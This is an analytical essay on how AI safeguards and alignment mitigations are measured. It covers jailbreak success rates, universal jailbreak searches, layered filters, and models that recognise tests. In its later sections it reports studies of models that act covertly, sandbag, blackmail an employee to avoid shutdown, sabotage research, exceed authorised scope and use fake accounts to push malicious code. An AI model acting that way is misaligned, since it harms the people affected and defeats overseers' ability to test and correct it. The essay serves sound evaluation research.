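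Like filters, access limits sometimes turn away honest people and admit dangerous ones. Their error rates are much harder to measure, because evaluators can't put 10,000 impostors through a vetting programme the way they can send a filter 10,000 test requests. A claim that access limits reduce risk therefore usually rests on an argument about who would get through, supported by a few trials at best.

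### Testing all four combinations

When a filtered model turns down a harmful request, either the filter or the model's refusal training could be responsible. Evaluators can separate the two effects by sending the same requests to a helpful-only version and a refusal-trained version of the model, with the filter off and then on. The invented results below show how often the user gets harmful help.

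| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusal training** | 95% | 5% |
| **Refusal training** | 20% | 3% |

Refusal training removes 75 percentage points when it is the only protection, but just 2 when the filter is also on. A company that reported only the result with both measures on could credit nearly all of the reduction to either one.

The table also shows that the two measures fail on some of the same requests rather than independently. Without refusal training, the filter lets through 5 of every 95 harmful answers, or about 5%. With refusal training, the model still gives harmful answers to 20% of requests. At that 5% rate, the filter would let through harmful answers to about 1% of requests, but the actual figure is 3%. The filter therefore misses 15% of these answers, nearly three times its rate without refusal training.

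The overlap doesn't prove that the layers share a specific flaw, since some requests may be hard for any safeguard to recognise, perhaps because they read like ordinary research questions. The 3% is an average over the test, and in either case an attacker who finds a wording that defeats both layers can keep using it.

Sharma and colleagues came close to running this test. In a random tenth of the prompts from their paid programme, 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against the refusal-trained model. Adding the input filter to the refusal-trained model cut its rate to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training alone therefore lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, and adding both filters lowered it by another 13.5.

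The researchers did not test the helpful-only model with the filters on, so the results don't show whether refusal training still made a difference alongside them, or how much the failures of the two overlapped. This test would have taken little extra work, since they already had both the model and the filters.

The success rate against the helpful-only model looks surprisingly low for a model that doesn't refuse. The researchers think participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers were often no longer harmful. The prompts also came from people trying to get past the whole system, so the sample probably makes refusal training look weaker than it would against direct requests.

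### Which layer produced the refusal

Users usually can't run such a test. They see an apology or a vague answer, and either layer could have caused it. Fable 5 users get a notice when a filter has sent their request to a weaker model, which makes the cause clearer than in most products. But the weaker model also has refusal training, so a user may get both a notice about the filter and a refusal from the weaker model. If the weaker model does answer, an evaluator who counts only refusals will record a failure even though the filter worked. Anthropic avoided this in its cybersecurity tests by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests.

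Fable 5 also launched with one safeguard that users couldn't see, which limited the model's help with developing advanced AI systems, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made it visible. While it was hidden, an outside tester could have mistaken a deliberately limited answer for a lack of ability.

Whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter matters most when one of these safeguards is removed. Suppose two companies' filtered models both give harmful help in 3% of cases, but with the filter off, the first company's model does so in 20% of cases and the second's in 90%. The two products look equally safe to the public, but if both companies turn off the filter for trusted customers, the second company's customers get a model that rarely refuses harmful requests. A company should therefore measure the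 refusal-trained model without the filter before it exempts any customer, because that is the model the customer will get.

If someone steals the weights, both companies lose the filter, and a competent thief can also undo the first company's refusal training. The top left figure in the table is therefore the relevant one for this threat, and neither company's 3% is very informative about it.

### Failures that layers share

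The number of safeguards around a model, which developers often cite to defend a release, is weak evidence of safety on its own because the safeguards may fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the layers always fail together. Dung and Mai were writing about ways of training models to behave well, but the same arithmetic applies to filters.

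Real layers fall somewhere between those extremes, and only evidence about joint failures can show where. The simplest way to collect it is to run every layer on every test request and record each verdict, even after one layer has blocked the request. In normal use, checking stops at the first block, so the company never learns whether later layers would have caught the same request.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Two text filters' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text filter's. Combining the probe with a text filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two text filters, even though the second text filter used far more compute than the probe. So a second layer seems to help more if it uses different information from the first.

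The researchers chose the best mix of scores using the same attacks on which they reported the results, so the results somewhat overstate how well the combination works, though a plain average did almost as well. A bigger worry is that the probe and the text filters were trained on much the same examples, and that the probe's training labels came from another of Anthropic's classifiers. If the written rules leave out a dangerous subject, or that classifier mislabels it, the probe and the filters could all miss it. A test that draws its questions from the same rules wouldn't reveal the gap.

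Except on vetted accounts, access limits seem to be a more independent layer, because fooling an identity check takes different skills from fooling a filter. The company relaxes the filter for customers who pass the check, so someone who steals a vetted account gets past both the identity check and the usual filter.

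## Measuring whether safeguards hold against attackers

The most direct way to find out whether filters, refusals and access limits work is to have someone attack them. The result depends on who attacks, how long they try and what counts as a success, so it can differ greatly between two honest tests of the same model.

### Five steps for testing safeguards

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards against misuse in five steps:

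1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards of each kind: system safeguards such as refusal training and filters, access safeguards such as identity checks, and maintenance safeguards such as finding and fixing new jailbreaks.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are good enough. It can come from experts who try to break them, from fixed sets of test prompts or from automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or check it.
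4. Plan regular retests, because people keep inventing new attacks after a release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The order of the steps matters because a company that tests first can write a requirement that its results already meet. The steps don't include a pass mark, so the company still has to decide how much evidence is enough. It should presumably require more evidence for a safeguard that has to stop organised criminals than for one that has to stop curious teenagers. One round of testing also can't measure maintenance safeguards, because they consist of what the company does afterwards.

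### Refusals, over-refusals and successful attacks

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to measure, but models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI asked four leading models 360 harmful questions about weapons and cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, repeating each question ten times without any jailbreak. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help on only one question. When FAR.AI then attacked the models, it found 249 reusable jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol.

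A refusal also doesn't guarantee that an answer is harmless. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models and read a random sample of answers that all the graders had judged harmful. About a fifth of them opened by refusing, or by presenting the material as educational, and most of these then gave the help anyway. Other answers contain no refusal but are too vague to help anyone. A count of refusals treats the first kind as safe and the second as a failure, so it can understate or overstate harm.

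A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses or blocks. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its about 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and scores each model separately on risk and over-refusal. Like a filter's false positive rate, the over-refusal score depends heavily on which harmless prompts the evaluators choose.

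The attack success rate counts harmful answers instead of missing refusals, but it depends on the grader. Franco had five AI models from different companies judge the same 6,840 suspected successes. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough, 5.76% if four votes are required, as in Franco's main results, and 1.37% if all five judges must agree. The number of votes required also affects the ranking, since Opus 4.8 looks less robust than the newer Fable 5.1 when one vote is enough but more robust when four are required.

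Attempts that get no reply also make attack success rates harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The most effective type of attack succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to this attack came from declining to engage. That is useful to know if one layer of the defences might fail. But an attacker who gets no reply gets no help, so the 5.0% rate seems a fairer description of the model in actual use.

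The success rate can also change a great deal when the attacker can respond to a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 closed models by the networking company Cisco, using both single prompts and longer conversations. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations, and the rates for Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%, but a fairly high one with single prompts, so the model that appeared safest depended on the test.

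Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated, single-prompt attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. Franco's attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks on the newer version, which may explain part of the increase. Both findings support the institute's fourth step. NIST likewise argues that security tests must keep changing, because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

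### The same prompts with and without an attack

A high attack success rate can mean that the attacks were effective or that the model would have given harmful answers anyway. To separate the two, evaluators can send a model the same requests with and without an attack and measure the drop in safety.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and gave each system every prompt in its plain form and again with known jailbreaks applied, always as a single message. For most kinds of harm, an answer counted as unsafe if it treated the harm as acceptable or gave practical help with it.

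Across the eight systems, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones.

The attacks also removed most of the difference between kinds of harm. Plain requests about violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 1.56% (three out of 192), but under attack the rate rose to 16.67%. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Models had refused these plain requests most reliably, but that was a poor predictor of how they would respond to attacks.

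Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 appeared to be safer under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but can't yet tell which is right. A system may have failed to interpret the altered request and so given a harmless answer. It may have detected the form of the attack and refused for that reason, or the automated grader may have failed to interpret a disguised harmful answer. Small gaps could also be due to chance. Each system's result without an attack is based on 264 answers, so at a rate of about 11% the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points either way.

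Applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests would help distinguish between these explanations. A system that also refused the harmless requests would be reacting to the form of the attack. One that replied with nonsense would probably have failed to understand the prompt.

On answers that people had also labelled, the grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report a 37.9% unsafe rate even for a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark's figure under attack was about half that. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough to compare systems.

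The 11.08% starting rate also depends partly on how the researchers selected prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often these models give harmful answers in general. They chose prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 systems in an earlier screening, then favoured those that most systems handled safely. This suits a study of attacks, because they wanted clearly dangerous requests that still drew some safe answers that an attack could turn unsafe.

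Attackers who download an open-weight model can remove its refusal training instead of jailbreaking it, so the results are most relevant to companies that host these eight systems for others.

### Searching for a universal jailbreak

Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many answers, so a trick that works once is of limited use. Evaluators therefore look for universal jailbreaks, but they define the term in different ways. When Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the British institute, Davies uses the term for a method that consistently gets harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical threats, biological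 threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. It tested 1,500 of these on each model. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per subject, retested the promising ones on 24 others, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72.

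| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. The cost figures come from the random search, so a skilled attacker would probably spend less. They also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so someone without it might spend much more. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would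 spend.

The first two costs in the table are the money FAR.AI spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each candidate jailbreak on a few requests, drops the weak ones and stops at the first that proves reliable. This estimate gives near-copies of the same attack less weight than separate discoveries. For a single subject, it comes to $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology.

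Biology is the exception because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in that subject. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), leaves out this exception when it describes a $58 attack that got harmful information from Grok in every subject. Filters may explain the biology result. Even without a jailbreak, at least 80% of biology requests to Grok and 97% of those to Gemini were blocked before the model could answer, while Gemini's service blocked almost no requests in the other subjects. This evidence is only suggestive because FAR.AI didn't test the models with their filters off.

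The totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of the real successes that human reviewers found in a sample of answers. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The reviewers found no real successes for the Claude and GPT models in the sample, so they couldn't estimate how often the grader would miss successes for those models.

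### How long an expert needs

Evaluators can also measure robustness by how much expert effort it takes to find a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for certain kinds of malicious request between two models released six months apart. This is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder, but the institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

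A ratio doesn't show how well protected the better model is. A fortyfold increase could be from 15 minutes to ten hours, which an attacker could manage in a weekend, or from ten hours to ten working weeks. The time to a first jailbreak also depends on luck and on the expert's experience, especially if the same person has already broken an earlier version. Davies adds that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. An unchanged model may therefore take less time to break next year.

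More recent information is less precise. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible, partly because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had made its fixes. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which require more resources but tend to work better against strong defences.

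This is why FAR.AI treats passing its test as a minimum. A model that fails can be broken with accessible methods that other companies already defend against, while a pass shows only that these 1,500 attacks didn't work. FAR.AI's result for Sol is still useful, because an attacker who can only combine known tricks probably couldn't break Sol.

### What a test with no successes can show

If evaluators make 1,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts, all of which would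 have to fail.

Low rates matter because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

A test of 1,000 attempts would miss this weakness more than a third of the time. So a company could run a fairly large test, honestly report no successes and still release a model that a patient attacker would almost certainly break.

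The same reasoning applies to a search for universal jailbreaks. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 was universal, so up to about 0.3% of all the attacks it could have assembled might be. There are more than 100 million possible attacks, so up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist, though the real number may well be zero. FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate its $14,200 figure, so that figure also depends on how much it searched.

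These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, partly because attackers reuse what works. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, or that one method in a thousand works every time. An attacker who needs 20 answers would need about 20,000 attempts in the first case. In the second, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to find the method and 20 more to use it. A test that reported only the average success rate would give both models the same score, even though the second would be far more dangerous.

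Successful methods also spread between people and between models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a month-long competition to make AI agents break their rules, reports about 60,000 violations in more than 2 million attempts. That is a success rate of only about 3%, yet attackers got every agent to break its rules. Between 15% and 50% of successful attacks also worked on another model, depending on the model. So a company can't assume that each new attacker has to find a method from scratch.

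Dependence can also make repeated attempts less useful than the formula suggests, because some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Franco counted the successful attacks in each of three rounds of refinement. Against both Fable models, more than half of the successes came in the first round. If every round had the same chance of success, about a third would have. Most of the easy requests had been unlocked by the end of that round, and further attempts on the rest were less likely to succeed.

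Attempts by evaluators can depend on each other too. A thousand small variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand different ideas. The rule of three does not account for this. A report of zero successes is more convincing if it describes the variety of the attacks as well as their number.

Some testers instead report the chance of at least one success within a fixed number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports such results from Gray Swan for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. This measure is clearer than a success rate alone, but it is hard to extrapolate to an attacker who makes more attempts. If attempts were independent, Gemini would have a 79% chance of failing within 1,000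 attacks. The true figure could be much lower if most attacks have no chance of working against it, or close to 100% if attackers learn as they go.

### How capable a model is after a jailbreak

An attack that gets past the safeguards may still produce a worse answer than an unprotected model would give, because a complicated jailbreak can distract the model or make the request hard to follow. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. If jailbreaks usually seriously damaged a model's abilities, a successful attack would be less worrying.

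Jailbreaks apparently reduce the accuracy of leading models only slightly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of difficult but harmless science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, which would lower a score of 60% to about 40%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible.

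The average for Opus 4.6 may even overstate how much jailbreaks damage accuracy in practice, because most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The strongest one, however, got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter, depending on which of three models the filter was protecting, and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the filter did no more damage to accuracy.

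Jailbreaks lowered performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested knowledge. In a preliminary test where a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 did a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average, so jailbreaks may be less useful for long projects. However, Penligent reports that the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 supported long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill.

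Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and assumed that harmless questions are a fair substitute for dangerous ones. They nevertheless recommend that safety cases for leading models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right, because the strongest attack reduced capability only slightly. A helpful-only model's score on knowledge questions is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a successful attacker could get from the model.

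The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a way to include this in ratings of individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, which focuses on cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A zero for capability means the attacker gains nothing beyond what existing tools offer, and a three means the model performs about as well as one without safeguards. The capability score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that anyone could find in minutes can still rate low if it provides nothing new. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

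## Mitigations for misaligned behaviour, and models that notice tests

To test for misconduct by the model itself, such as lying about its work or sabotaging a project, evaluators put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. These tests have no attacker, unlike jailbreak tests, in which a person or program tries to get something harmful out of the model. The developer then compares the rates of misbehaviour before and after a mitigation, which is usually further training.

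A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves less often in tests after training, the training may have given it better dispositions, in which case it should also be safer in real use. But the model may only have become better at recognising tests, or may have learned to behave well only in situations that closely resemble its training.

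The table gives invented figures for a model whose dispositions don't change at all.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model recognises the test | 20% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises the test | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't | 15% | 15% |
| Overall misbehaviour in the test | 12.4% | 3.3% |

The overall rate of misbehaviour in tests falls by almost three-quarters because the model recognises more of the tests. If it mistakes real work for a test 5% of the time both before and after training, its rate of misbehaviour in real use stays at about 14%, so the training has not made it safer. Better test recognition could also explain the fall in Anthropic's sandbox test, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

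### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming.

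Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason, before acting, about a written set of principles against covert action. They then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that were meant to be very different from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The variety of the environments makes narrow training a less likely explanation for the fall in covert actions. The possibility that the models recognised the tests is harder to dismiss. In their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, the models often mentioned that they might be in a test of alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers concluded that awareness might account for at least part of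 the fall.

The training probably did improve o3's dispositions, because recognising tests is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4%. Awareness lowers the rate, so o3's original rate in tests it didn't recognise must have been at least its average of 13%. If training left that rate unchanged, the trained model could have reached 0.4% overall only by recognising at least about 97% of the tests (1 − 0.4/13), which seems a lot for a model from 2025.

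The size of the improvement is much less certain. The calculation treats all the environments as alike, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The results would also fit a partial improvement in o3's dispositions combined with a partial increase in how often it recognises tests. Training made o3 about 30 times less likely to act covertly in these tests, but that ratio may not apply to its ordinary work.

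### Training against blackmail

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of later work on the problem. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation.

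The full account is more useful than the perfect score because it shows which kinds of training carried over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4, they averaged the results of three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

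The researchers first trained on scenarios very similar to the tests. About 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had a model write responses that explained its ethical reasons for behaving well. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of the tests improved scores on those tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. They describe this training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained only two released models on such near-copies, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but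 in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

A different dataset worked better. In its examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of the wider assessment. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

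This is fairly good evidence that the gain from the advice data was broader than the three tests. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 are also unlikely to have recognised the blackmail scenario from published accounts, because Anthropic finished pretraining both models before it published the scenario. A model could still find the scenario contrived. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model originally misbehaved for a similar reason, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on how AI systems behave in fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

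The researchers tested this idea by training on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories, which weren't about blackmail, with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues say that a 0% rate on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution with four further failures in leading models from several developers: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels used for AI monitoring, and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies show that good behaviour in the blackmail test doesn't establish how models behave elsewhere, but they have no before-and-after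 comparison, so they can't show how much any company's training against blackmail helped.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This improvement, whatever its cause, didn't extend to a different situation that the AI Security Institute simulated. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that the victim relies on.

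### Are alignment tests weak evidence?

Critics can make a general case against relying on such results. It has four premises:

1. Recent models recognise many alignment tests.
2. Recognising a test changes how they behave.
3. Developers often can't tell when this has happened.
4. The worst failures may need conditions that no test includes.

If all four are true, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of a low rate in real use. OpenAI and Anthropic accept much of this, and they disagree with the critics mostly about how much evidence the tests still provide.

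Hardly anyone disputes that models recognise tests. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than being convinced of it, and a model that suspects a test everywhere can't tell tests from real work. But the figure makes a 97% recognition rate, which seemed high for o3, look plausible for a current model.

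OpenAI expects models' ability to notice tests to become a bigger problem. Its *How we measure alignment* says that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. Because thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, he takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

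Recognising a test affects models' behaviour less predictably than the anti-scheming study might suggest. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

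Hsu and Arnesen attribute this result to models often guessing wrongly what the test was for. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings. It succeeded in 22.8% of attempts where it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. The comparison can't fully establish that wrong guesses caused the failures, since unclear warnings might have caused both. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

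OpenAI draws some reassurance from this study because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for ranking models, which is reasonable support for a claim that one model behaves better than another. But a ranking doesn't show the size of a mitigation's effect, which is what a developer claims when it reports a fall from 13% to 0.4%.

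Developers can read a model's written reasoning to find out whether recognising a test affected the result, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol, even though Astra wrote out less of its reasoning. Astra may therefore have recognised tests more often than it mentioned them. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this awareness weakened the evidence from its own tests.

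The other way is to examine the model's internal computations. Anthropic applied interpretability tools, which are meant to identify what those computations represent, to transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model then scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts reached the level at which the evidence connected awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score doesn't show whether awareness made those choices better or worse, so it isn't enough on its own to correct the results.

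Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic added that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or for reasons of its own, such as a better chance of deployment or less monitoring. Anthropic would then underestimate the model's capability as well as its propensity to misbehave.

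OpenAI also accepts that some serious failures may be too rare to see in routine use, or may need conditions that its tests don't cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring.

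Both companies mainly reply that they don't rely on these tests alone. Anthropic says it keeps separate lines of argument, such as monitoring during use, that don't depend on realistic tests. OpenAI combines test scores with evidence from training, internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial audits. This is a good reply when judging whether a release is safe overall, but a poor one when judging how much a particular training method achieved, because that estimate still comes mostly from the tests.

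### What a bad result shows

The case against alignment tests applies mainly to good results. An incident in the summer of 2026 made it much harder to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real.

The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access but without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It once used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

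Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

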